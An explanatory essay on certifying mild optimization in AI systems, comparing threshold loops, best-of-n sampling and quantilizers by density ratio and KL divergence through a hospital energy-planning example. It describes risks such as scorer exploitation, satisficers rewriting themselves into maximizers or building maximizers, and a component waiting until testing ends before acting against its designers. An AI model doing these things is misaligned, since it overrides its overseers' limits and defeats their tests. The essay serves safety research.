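# Certifying mild optimization by construction or by observed behavior

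## What mild optimization is and what certifying it would mean

Optimization is search guided by a score. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describe it as using a function to score the options in a space and choosing one that scores highly. A route planner, for example, scores routes by travel time and picks a fast one. Search can be weaker or stronger, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents its strength by a number k. At k = 0 the search leaves the starting distribution over outcomes unchanged, and as k grows the probability concentrates on the outcomes with the highest scores.

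An AI system optimizes mildly if it pursues a goal only until the result is good enough, with limited search for extreme solutions. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed mild optimization among eight research problems for keeping capable systems in line with their operators' intentions. They wrote that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they were weak, so their mildness might not last as they improved. Designers would have to build mildness in and then show that they had succeeded.

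### Why strong search finds the errors in a score

The score that a system searches against is nearly always a stand-in for what people want, and it leaves some things out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system told to make money on the stock market, whose score ignores whether it causes a crash. Weak search may never run into such a gap, but strong search tends to, because an option can rank highest by being either good or overrated, and harder search turns up more overrated options. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people optimize for it.

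*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example.

| Output | Share of the generator's draws | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The score in this example looks fine on ordinary output because it ranks A above B. But a search for the maximum score always returns C, whose true quality of 0.4 is below the 0.74 average of an unselected draw. A milder rule, which takes the first draw scoring above 0.6, returns A 49 times out of 51 and raises the average true quality to 0.88.

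The same thing happens with trained networks. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) had a simulated robot arm open a drawer, starting from a policy that imitated demonstrations. At each step, a planner sampled 256 action sequences around that policy's own plan, rated them with a learned scorer, and acted on an average weighted towards the high scores. A temperature setting controlled how steep the weighting was. One author supplied 300 comparisons to train the scorer, which reached 97% accuracy on comparisons held back from training. The imitating policy alone opened the drawer in all 10 runs, and the planner with the gentlest search opened it in all 20. With hard search, the planner opened it in none of 20 runs, and in a recorded episode the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

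Hard search with a perfect scorer opened the drawer every time, so the learned scorer's errors caused the failures. These experiments used small networks in simulation, and harder search against a learned scorer helped on a window-opening task. The lesson that carries over is that the usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem.

### One pink car

The standard example of mild optimization is a system whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild system paints the car and stops, while one that optimizes hard may go on to paint every car it can reach, or use enormous resources to raise its score very slightly.

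Capping the utility, the number that expresses how good an outcome is, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further pink cars add nothing. Success is never certain, so the system has to rank plans by expected utility. If a plan succeeds with probability P, its expected utility is 1 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = P, so the system ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. Spare cars, cameras to check the paint and guards to keep everybody away from it each raise that chance slightly, and it can always be raised further. Taylor and colleagues make the same point with a system told to produce exactly 1,000 paperclips, which uses every available resource to make sure that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors are working.

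One could instead accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This rule permits a mild plan but doesn't require one, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes. Whether the system is mild then depends on which plans its search produces, and no rewording of the goal can settle that.

Mildness also differs from low impact. A system told to minimize its side effects can pursue that goal to extremes too, for instance by putting great effort into keeping bystanders from noticing it.

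*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that mild optimization would significantly reduce performance because it restricts all planning, and doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify that loss. This is a forecast, and the paper notes that most of the methods in that part of its plan remain untested in frontier systems.

### The parts of a mild design, and two measures of selection

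Most concrete proposals have three parts. A sampler produces candidate options, a scorer rates them as a stand-in for what the designers want, and an outer loop, which is a hand-written rule, calls both and selects one option. The sampler and often the scorer are learned components, meaning trained networks. The base distribution is the distribution of options the sampler draws from before any selection.

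Loops differ in how they select an option. A threshold loop draws options until one scores above a fixed level, then returns it. Best-of-n draws n options and returns the one with the highest score. A quantilizer ranks the options in the base distribution by score and returns a random one from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%.

Loops can be compared by their density ratio, which measures how far selection has moved the output from the base distribution. The ratio is the largest factor by which selection multiplies the probability of any option. Suppose the sampler yields option A with probability 0.9 and option B with probability 0.1, and after selection each comes out half the time. Selection has multiplied the probability of A by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and that of B by 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the density ratio is 5.

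The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) takes the logarithm of each factor and averages over the selected distribution:

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If selection returned B every time, the density ratio would be 10 and the KL divergence ln 10, about 2.3 nats. With no selection at all the density ratio is 1 and the KL divergence 0.

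The density ratio is a worst-case measure. If it is 5, an option that the sampler produces with probability x is chosen with probability at most 5x. KL divergence, the more common measure of optimization pressure in machine learning, is an average. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as a language model moved away from its starting point, true quality first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then stalled or fell, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

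Aouad and colleagues derive the square root in a simple model, in which the options' true values are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An inequality from information theory limits the average gain from K nats of selection to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest value of that expression is σ√(2K), so half a nat of selection raises the average by at most one standard deviation, and two nats raise it by at most two. This bound depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme options very rare.

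### A hospital's energy bill

The running example is a made-up assistant that proposes plans to cut a hospital's energy bill. Its sampler is a language model trained to write the plans that the hospital's managers write, so the base distribution consists of plans like installing LED lamps in the corridors, switching to a new electricity tariff and doing laundry at night. Its scorer is a network that predicts savings. One plan in 10,000 is harmful, such as shutting off the ventilation in the isolation ward overnight, and it scores very high because the scorer counts kilowatt-hours but not infections.

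An assistant that returns one plan at random does harm once in 10,000 times, while one that searches 100,000 plans for the top score will almost certainly return a harmful one. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the same contrast with a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, but a hard enough search may end up choosing only among bad apples.

A limit on KL divergence that looks strict can still let a rare disaster become a hundred times more likely. Suppose a loop returns the harmful plan 1% of the time, up from 1 in 10,000, and otherwise draws harmless plans in their usual proportions. Its density ratio is 100, but its KL divergence is only 0.01 × ln 100 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999), or about 0.036 nats.

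In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) discuss a related case, a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. An agent that acted at random could do little harm, because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted. The danger comes from a very capable agent that maximizes a flawed score based on outages and test results. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, catastrophe comes from this kind of competence, and that limiting capability by the right amount makes outcomes both safe and valuable. Finding the right amount for a real system is harder. For quantilizers, Taylor and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding a base distribution that is safe to draw from at random and whose top 1% will still probably do the job.

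### What a certificate has to state

A certificate is a stated claim about a system, together with its scope and the evidence or proof that backs it. "The assistant optimizes mildly" is too vague to certify. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to measure optimization. The density ratio and KL divergence only partly solve this problem, because they measure distance from a given base distribution. A usable claim would be that the hospital's assistant returns a harmful plan at most once in 1,000 requests. The claim should also cover any search the assistant causes other systems to run. The assistant could select a plan mildly, yet that plan could hand the hospital's controls to another program with orders to minimize the bill, and that program would then do the hard search.

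The certificate also has to specify the sampler, the scorer, the number of draws, and the kinds of request it covers. Retraining the sampler may change its base distribution, so a certificate that assumed the old distribution is no longer valid after retraining.

The backing can be a proof, a set of tests, an inspection of the networks or some mixture. The robot planner shows how these depend on each other. Bakshi and Bose prove that the true gain from selection can fall short of the gain the scorer reports by at most the spread of the scorer's errors across the candidate plans times a measure of how far selection has moved the distribution. Given a correct upper limit on that spread, the planner can choose a search strength that guarantees selection won't lower the average true value of its plans. If the limit is as large as the spread of the scores themselves, only a strength of zero guarantees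 this.

The proof is elementary and holds for any scorer, but someone has to supply the limit. Bakshi and Bose estimated it from rankings of 100 pairs of candidate plans. When the rankings came from the person whose judgments had trained the scorer, the arm opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs, because the check could not reveal errors that the labeller and the scorer shared. With the other author's rankings, it succeeded in all 10 runs, though it barely searched. Bakshi and Bose describe the calibrated rule as an empirical safeguard and do not claim a certificate for each situation the robot meets.

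### Construction and behavior

One way to certify a mild optimizer is to examine how it is built. The outer loop is a few lines of code that anyone can read, and simple arithmetic limits how much it can favor any option. If the hospital's harmful plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the base distribution and the density ratio is at most 10, the plan comes out at most once in 1,000 requests, however badly the scorer overrates it and even if nobody has thought of it. But this arithmetic takes the base distribution as given. A trained network may be an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, which is a learned component that itself searches for options that do well on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) warns that when training produces such a component, safety properties of the training objective may not carry over to it. The outer loop's guarantee can fail in the same way.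 If the sampler already searches for plans with extreme savings, the 1 in 10,000 figure no longer describes its output, and even a mild outer loop is choosing among extreme plans.

The other route is to test what the system does. Evaluators can give the assistant many tasks and check whether it stops at a good enough plan. Taylor and colleagues suggested games with exploitable glitches, where a mild player would score well without using the glitches. These tests cover the learned components as well as the loop, and they require no theory of how the networks work inside. But they cover only the situations that the evaluators try. If the assistant fails once in 10,000 requests, a thousand test runs will show no failure about nine times out of ten. More runs help with that, but not with failures that appear only under other conditions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a score can hold up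 under weak optimization and then break down with little or no warning when the optimization gets stronger. They add that a component working against its designers would have reason to wait until the testing was over.

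## Loops that accept the first option good enough

The threshold loop goes back to economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon doubted that people choose the best option, because they could not do the calculations in any complex situation. He proposed that a person sets an aspiration level, or satisfactory result, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Somebody selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. Simon called this satisficing, as he recalled in his 1978 Nobel lecture.

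Simon wanted to explain how people cope with limited knowledge and computing power. He used two chess positions to test the method of accepting the first option that is good enough. A sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position. In AI safety, the method is instead attractive because a system that stops at the first satisfactory option has fewer chances to find extreme ones.

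*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than 60 years of research in economics, psychology and management. It concludes that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where they aren't. This suggests that the amount of performance lost by satisficing in AI systems will vary a lot with the task, though it doesn't settle whether Google DeepMind is right to expect a large loss.

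### The loop and its guarantee

For the hospital's assistant, the loop looks like this:

1. Fix a bar, such as a predicted saving of 5%.
2. Draw a plan from the sampler.
3. Have the scorer predict the plan's saving.
4. If the prediction reaches the bar, return the plan and stop.
5. Otherwise discard the plan and go back to step 2.

An auditor can read these steps in a minute and check that the program follows them. The loop stops at the first plan that passes, so it doesn't keep searching to turn a 6% saving into 7%. It never compares two passing plans, so a predicted saving of 40% counts for no more than one of 6%. Overrating a plan can make it pass, but overrating it further has no effect.

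A short calculation shows how much the loop can favor any one plan. Let p be the probability that a single draw yields a particular passing plan, and let w be the share of all draws that pass. The loop returns that plan on draw k if the first k − 1 draws all fail and the next one is the plan, which has probability (1 − w)^(k−1) × p. Adding this up over every k gives

p × [1 + (1 − w) + (1 − w)² + …] = p/w.

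The loop samples from the base distribution conditioned on passing. If a plan drawn from the base distribution passes with probability w, each passing plan becomes 1/w times as likely as before, and each failing plan gets probability zero. This density ratio is the same for every plan the loop can return, so the KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/w). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove the same results for language models, where they call the loop rewind-and-repeat, and note that it takes 1/w draws on average. A quantilizer has the same bound, with its fraction q in place of w.

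No rule that always returns a passing plan can be milder than this by either measure. Such a rule puts all its probability on plans that made up only a share w of the base distribution, so at least one of them must become at least 1/w times as likely. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that, of all distributions that always satisfy a constraint, the conditioned one is closest to the original model in KL divergence. They also note that ordinary fine-tuning never brings any output's probability to exactly zero. Training alone therefore cannot guarantee that every output passes, but a run-time check can, which is a reason to keep the loop explicit.

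### A high bar is strong optimization

Suppose 1 plan in 16 passes the bar, so the density ratio is 16. Harmful plans make up 1 in 10,000 of the sampler's draws, so at most 16 requests in 10,000, or 0.16%, end in a harmful plan, even if every harmful plan passes.

Now suppose the managers raise the threshold until only 2 plans in every 10,000 pass. If the one harmful plan in every 10,000 always passes, the assistant does harm half the time.

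| Share of plans that pass | Density ratio, and average number of draws | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 10% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5,000 | 8.5 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 100% |

The program is the same in every row except for the value of w. An auditor who knows that the assistant uses a threshold loop, but doesn't know w, therefore knows almost nothing about how hard it optimizes.

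A loop of this form can be a maximizer. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon works out the best acceptance price for a house seller who knows the probabilities of future offers. Each day's acceptance price should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and choosing optimally afterward. Like a satisficer, this seller takes the first offer above the acceptance price, and doing so maximizes the expected sale price.

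The bar for "good enough" can also move. In Simon's account, people's aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. He allowed in his Nobel lecture that in the long run this adjustment might be equivalent to optimal choice, once search costs are included. A hospital that raised its bar every time the assistant met it would gradually move down the table.

A fixed bar can give very different values of w. Saving 5% may be easy in an old building and nearly impossible in one with new boilers and insulation, so the same bar might pass 1 plan in 16 for one hospital and 1 in 5,000 for another. An auditor can estimate w from the logs, because the average number of draws is 1/w. Beirami and colleagues also give an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence that uses only the number of draws, M. Each run contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first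 draw passed, and the estimate is the average over repeated runs. An auditor would want to calculate these averages separately for each kind of request, since an average over all requests can hide a few very hard ones.

The logs become misleading if the sampler has been trained to imitate the loop's output. To avoid long waits, Kim and colleagues first train a sampler to approximate the conditioned distribution and then run the loop on the new sampler's output. This works well for their purpose, which is to produce text that meets a constraint, such as containing a required phrase, while staying close to what the original model would have written. But it hides the selection that a certificate of mildness has to measure. If the hospital's sampler were trained to reproduce the output of the 1-in-5,000 loop perfectly, every draw would pass and the loop would stop immediately, with a density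 ratio of 1 relative to the new sampler, but half the plans would still be harmful. (Kim and colleagues prove that an exact match is impossible in general, but a near match would cause the same problem.) The certificate has to measure selection from the original base distribution, because that is the distribution for which somebody had reason to believe the 1 in 10,000 figure.

### Limiting the number of attempts

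The loop as written runs forever if no plan passes, and for a very long time if hardly any do. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports a similar problem in a mathematical model of goal-directed choice, where exploration does not settle when the satisfaction level is too high. The obvious repair is to cap the number of draws, so that after N failures the assistant reports that it found nothing and stops.

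The cap also provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on w. The sum in the earlier calculation now ends after N terms, each at most 1, so the total is at most N, and no plan can become more than N times as likely as under the base distribution. With 16 attempts, the chance of a harmful plan is at most 0.16% on any request, wherever the bar is set. The hospital with new boilers will usually get no plan, which is a much better failure than searching hard for one.

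*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models. Its loop samples at most T answers from a model and uses a second model, the guide, to decide which to reject. The proof replaces the probability of having rejected all the earlier answers with 1, its maximum. This gives each output's probability an upper limit that holds for every prompt, including those an attacker writes.

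The guarantee limits the rate of harm per request, but users care about the plans they receive. With the bar at 1 in 5,000 and 16 attempts, the assistant returns a plan on only about 0.32% of requests. Half of those plans may be harmful, even though the rate of harm per request stays at 0.16%. A manager who resubmitted the request until a plan arrived would need about 313 tries on average and would then face a 50% chance of harm. So the cap has to count every attempt at the same problem, including retries by a user or another program.

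### When the system chooses the order

Every bound so far assumes that the draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution. If the system chooses the order in which it presents options, the loop guarantees only that the result passes the bar.

If the hospital's sampler is replaced with a planner that lists plans from the highest predicted saving to the lowest, the first plan is to shut off the ventilation in the isolation ward. It passes, and the loop stops. The probability of choosing that plan has risen from 1 in 10,000 to certainty, and even a cap of one attempt would not have prevented it. Anyone reading the log would see that the system accepted the first plan it considered.

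Simon had already noticed that a satisficer's choice can depend heavily on the order in which it examines options. Buyers make offers on a house in a definite sequence, so "the first satisfactory offer" has a precise meaning. A chess player who sees a forced win generally plays it without looking for another, but Simon wrote that it would be very hard to predict which win the player finds, because no theory predicts the order of examination. When several options are good enough, whatever determines that order also determines which one the satisficer chooses.

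A developer might also lose the fixed distribution in a less obvious way, by showing the language model its rejected plans and asking for something that saves more. This is a sensible way to get better plans, but it changes the distribution with each draw, and by the tenth attempt the ventilation plan may no longer be a 1-in-10,000 event. A trained sampler that searches internally could have the same effect on the first draw.

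*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) contains a proof for a loop in which the distribution for each draw may depend on all the earlier draws. The loop corrects for these changes by weighting each option by its probability under a chosen target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Both probabilities must be calculable. For a planner that sorts its own ideas, the second probability may be 1, leaving no randomness to correct.

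### Plans that create a maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2016 agenda that listed mild optimization as a research problem, has the more basic objection that a bar such as 0.95 expected utility allows extreme plans, including building a second system that maximizes. If the first system can edit its own code, it may also turn itself into a maximizer.

Yudkowsky describes this as a lack of reflective stability. A satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing, so it would be willing to build another satisficer. But it can also approve of other ways of choosing, including maximization, and nothing in its rule requires it to keep its current one. It could shift toward maximizing without a complete rewrite, because wherever a plan involves a choice, taking the top-ranked solution may be as easy as taking a random good one, and its threshold permits both.

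Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer is likely to turn itself into a maximizer, as well as being permitted to. His example is a system with a target of nine expected paperclips, which is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another, so a maximizer's expected utility is at least as high. If some strategy would let the satisficer reach its target, it could therefore also get there by becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer choose the strategy. This is the easier route if the strategy is complicated and the system can rewrite itself simply, as a self-improving system might.

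The inequality in this argument is sound, but it shows only that becoming a maximizer is good enough. To conclude that a satisficer will become one, Armstrong must also assume that the system finds the easy route first. Readers raised this in the replies, and one pointed out that satisficing does not define what happens when two options both meet the target. That reader thought that specifying this well enough might make a safe satisficer possible.

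Drawing plans from a fixed sampler is one way to limit how often the loop returns a plan that creates a maximizer. If one plan in a million under the base distribution does so, a loop that accepts 1 plan in 16 returns such a plan at most 16 times in a million, however easy the plan would be to carry out. This bound helps only if such plans are rare under the base distribution, and they may not be. Hospital managers already buy software that adjusts heating and cooling to minimize cost, and a sampler trained on their plans will propose more of it. If 1 plan in 20 hands control to a strong optimizer, the same loop could return such a plan up to 80% of the time.

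A reader called BruceyB offered a case in which a satisficer has to change to meet its target. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss Sally can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for ten and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can meet her target by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

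Sally's difficulty comes from applying the rule afresh at every step. If she chose a complete strategy at the start, she could pick "refuse the nine" without rewriting anything, as another reader noted, though she would then act just as a maximizer does. This favors having the hospital's assistant run the loop once over whole plans, without access to its own code. The assistant would then have neither the reason nor the means to rewrite itself, but it could still choose a plan that sets up a maximizer somewhere else.

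Armstrong later looked for a design without this tendency. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes a doubly bounded satisficer, which aims to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. This satisficer generally won't turn itself into a maximizer of that utility, because a maximizer might overshoot the upper bound. Armstrong says the design isn't directly useful, and claims only that it doesn't become a maximizer directly. In a world without uncertainty, for example, it could still become a maximizer of a different function that is highest when the utility is between the bounds.

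The hospital could apply the idea by accepting only plans with predicted savings between 5% and 8%. This would reject the ventilation plan, whose score is very high. But if the narrower range cut the share of plans accepted from 1 in 16 to 1 in 32, the density ratio would double, and so would the limit on harm from dangerous plans that the scorer places inside the range. The 8% cap helps if the dangerous plans have extreme scores, but otherwise it weakens the guarantee.

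Yudkowsky would expect a satisficer to stay mild under two conditions. Every step of its thinking would have to run locally, on fixed and known algorithms that satisfice and definitely don't maximize. It also could not set up any computation in its environment, or any conditional step in its plans, more complicated than a pocket calculator. The five steps of the hospital's loop meet the first condition. The loop's sampler and scorer may be fixed once training ends, but nobody has written down the algorithms they run. An ordinary plan for a modern heating system would break the second condition, because it already contains more computation than a pocket calculator.

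## Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

How hard a threshold loop optimizes depends on how many plans meet the threshold, which nobody can determine from the code. Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers avoid this problem because their designers specify the strength of selection in the program, as either the number of draws n or the top fraction q.

Best-of-n is already widely used. Beirami and colleagues mention that developers use it to improve a language model's answers at run time, and that the developers of Llama 2 used its outputs for further training. Attackers also use it, drawing answers until one breaks the model's safety rules. Quantilizers have had little practical use. Jessica Taylor, lead author of the 2016 agenda that listed mild optimization, proposed them around the same time. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in December 2024, describes them as more a theoretical tool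 than a practical design.

### Why neither rule can favor a plan by more than a fixed factor

Best-of-n can return a plan only if the plan is among the n draws. If a single draw yields the plan with probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws yields it is at most p + p + … + p = np. The density ratio is therefore at most n. The proof doesn't depend on the scores, so the bound holds even if an attacker designed the scorer. The same argument applies to sets of plans, so if a single draw yields a harmful plan with probability p, best-of-n returns a harmful plan with probability at most np.

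Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability when no two plans share a score. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than the plan in question. All n draws score no higher than the plan with probability Fⁿ, and all of them score strictly lower with probability (F − p)ⁿ. Best-of-n returns the plan in the cases that separate these two, so the probability is

Fⁿ − (F − p)ⁿ,

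which for a rare plan is about n × Fⁿ⁻¹ × p. With n = 16, a plan at the very top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely. A plan that beats 15/16 of the base distribution becomes about 6 times as likely, and a plan in the middle of the ranking almost disappears.

A quantilizer with q = 1/16 samples from the top-scoring sixteenth of the base distribution and keeps the plans' relative probabilities. These plans had a total probability of 1/16, so each becomes 16 times as likely. A plan that straddles the cutoff gets only the remaining probability, which is less than 16 times its base probability, and plans below the cutoff get zero. In general, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, regardless of the scorer.

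Nobody can rank every plan that a language model might write, but a program can draw 1,600 plans, sort them by score, and return a random one of the top 100. The bound still holds. A plan that the model writes with probability p appears 1,600 × p times on average among the draws, and the program returns each copy with probability at most 1/100, so it returns that plan with probability at most 16p. In general, drawing N plans and returning a random one of the top m has a density ratio of at most N/m, and best-of-16 is the case where N is 16 and m is 1. An auditor needs to know both N and m, because a program that draws 1,600 plans may have the same worst case as one that draws 16.

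### The same worst case with different averages

The table below compares the two rules for the hospital, where one plan in 10,000 is harmful. The last two rows assume that no two plans have the same score.

| | Best-of-16 | Quantilizer with q = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the density ratio | 16 | 16 |
| Highest possible rate of harm | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| KL divergence from the base distribution | at most 1.84 nats | 2.77 nats |
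| Chance of outscoring a fresh draw from the base | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Chance of returning a plan from outside the top sixteenth | 36% | 0% |

If the harmful plans have the highest scores, both designs make them about 16 times as likely. An auditor who compared the designs by KL divergence would still call best-of-16 much milder. Its KL divergence is lower because it often returns a plan that isn't in the top sixteenth, which does nothing to protect the hospital from the plans at the very top.

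The 1.84 figure comes from the expression ln n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers on language models used as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. The derivation treats a plan's rank as a continuous quantity u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that factor over the plans that best-of-n returns is ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n). Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

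The mistake is on the safe side, since the formula overestimates how far selection has moved the output. It also matters little for long texts, because each possible output is usually very improbable. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the base distribution with probability at most n/(n + 1). When there are no ties, the n draws and the fresh one are equally likely to score highest because they all come from the same distribution, so the fresh one wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Best-of-n's win rate is then 80% with n = 4, 94.1% with n = 16, and 98.5% with n = 64. Going from 16 to 64 adds about four percentage points to the win rate and quadruples the limit on harm. Beirami and colleagues conclude that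 very good trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence are available with n below 1,000. For the hospital, an n near the top of that range would allow a rate of harm near 10%.

### Taylor's three results

This section has so far treated each plan as either harmful or harmless. Taylor's theorems cover harm of any size by giving each plan a hidden cost, the amount by which its score exceeds its true value. Nobody knows a particular plan's hidden cost. Taylor assumes only that it is never negative, so the score may overrate a plan but never underrates one, and that its average under the base distribution is a small number k.

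A quantilizer returns each plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times as high. If the base distribution's expected cost is at most k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q. In MIRI's example, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of plans has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

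Taylor also proved that no other rule can give a stronger guarantee. If a selection rule has a density ratio of t, suppose it reaches that ratio at plan a, whose base probability is p(a). An adversary can set the cost of plan a to k/p(a) and the cost of every other plan to zero, which keeps the average cost under the base distribution at k. The rule returns plan a with probability t × p(a), so its average cost is t × k, which is the worst case for any rule with that density ratio.

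The proof gives no guarantee for rules that can return a plan the base distribution never produces, because such a plan can have any cost without changing k. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this affects a popular compromise, in which a system adds a bonus for resembling human demonstrations and picks the option with the highest total. When options vary continuously, each option has a base probability of zero, so a rule that settles on one of them has no limit on its cost.

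A quantilizer achieves the highest possible average score when no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely. It raises the probability of the best plan to that limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. Best-of-n has the same limit when n = 1/q, but its average score is lower because it gives some probability to plans further down the ranking.

Together, these results guarantee that a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. The designers can use this bound to choose q. Suppose the predicted savings of the hospital's plans follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 percentage points, and one plan in 10,000 has a hidden harm equivalent to 1,000 points, so k = 0.1.

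| q | Average predicted saving | Largest average hidden cost | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 1/16 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 1/20 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 1/100 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 15.8 | 100.0 | −84.2 |

The possible cost grows in proportion to 1/q, but the predicted saving grows only with its logarithm, so the guarantee peaks at q = 1/20 and falls sharply as q shrinks further. In this example, best-of-16 would have an average predicted saving of 6.8 points, compared with 7.5 for the quantilizer with the same worst case.

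The best q depends on k, which the algorithm can't be used to find. If k were actually 1 instead of 0.1, the quantilizer with q = 1/20 could lose 12 points on average. Someone has to argue that costs under the base distribution are small, which is harder when the sampler is a trained network.

### Many small selections

These bounds cover a single selection, but many systems select repeatedly. Suppose the hospital's assistant builds a plan in 50 steps, drawing four candidates at each step and keeping the one with the highest score. If a harm needs only one bad choice, selection at that step makes the harm at most four times as likely as it would be if the sampler continued the same unfinished plan without selection.

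If a harm needs k unlikely choices and best-of-4 is applied to each, the factors multiply, and the harm can become up to 4ᵏ times as likely. That is a factor of 1,024 for five choices and about a million for ten. The increase is smaller when the individual choices are common, but it can still be large. For example, shutting down the isolation ward might take five steps, each harmless alone and each with a 1 in 4 chance under the base distribution. Without selection, all five occur together about 0.1% of the time. If each step scores highest among its alternatives, best-of-4 picks it with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%, and all five occur together 15% of the time.

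Taylor gave an extreme example in which a trading system buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and its base distribution gives each option even odds. Another computer happens to record each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. One of the possible records is the source code of a hostile AI. If the system makes the trades that spell out this code, each trade is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the whole sequence would essentially never occur by chance.

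Applying best-of-n to successive blocks of text is attractive because, as Beirami and colleagues note, it generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller. A certificate that gave only the value of n would make such a system look mild. Choosing the best of 40 complete answers has a density ratio of at most 40, whereas choosing the best of 4 for each of 50 blocks can have one as high as 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰.

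### Selecting whole episodes

One remedy is to sample several complete plans and select among them. Choosing the best of four plans has a density ratio of at most 4, however many steps each plan contains. For a 50-step plan, this method generates 200 steps, the same number as choosing the best of four candidates at each step.

Choosing among complete plans selects less strongly than choosing at every step. Suppose that a plan's score is the sum of 50 independent step scores, each from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of four draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of four at every step raises the total by about 51σ. The totals of complete plans have a standard deviation of √50 × σ, so choosing the best of four plans raises the total by only about 7.3σ. To match the gain from stepwise selection, the assistant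 would need to draw trillions of complete plans, and the upper bound on its density ratio would then also be in the trillions.

Taylor illustrates the same trade-off with two independent games. In each game the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that many points, and the base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer that picks from the top eighth in each game separately scores 1.88 points on average, but it picks from only 1/64 of all pairs of numbers, so its density ratio is 64. A quantilizer that picks from the top eighth of all pairs scores 1.67 on average, with a density ratio of 8.

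Selecting whole episodes also requires a way to try them out. The assistant can write 16 plans before anybody carries one out, but a controller that adjusts the heating every hour can't run the same winter 16 times and keep the best result. It would need a simulator, and the scores would then contain the simulator's errors as well as the scorer's.

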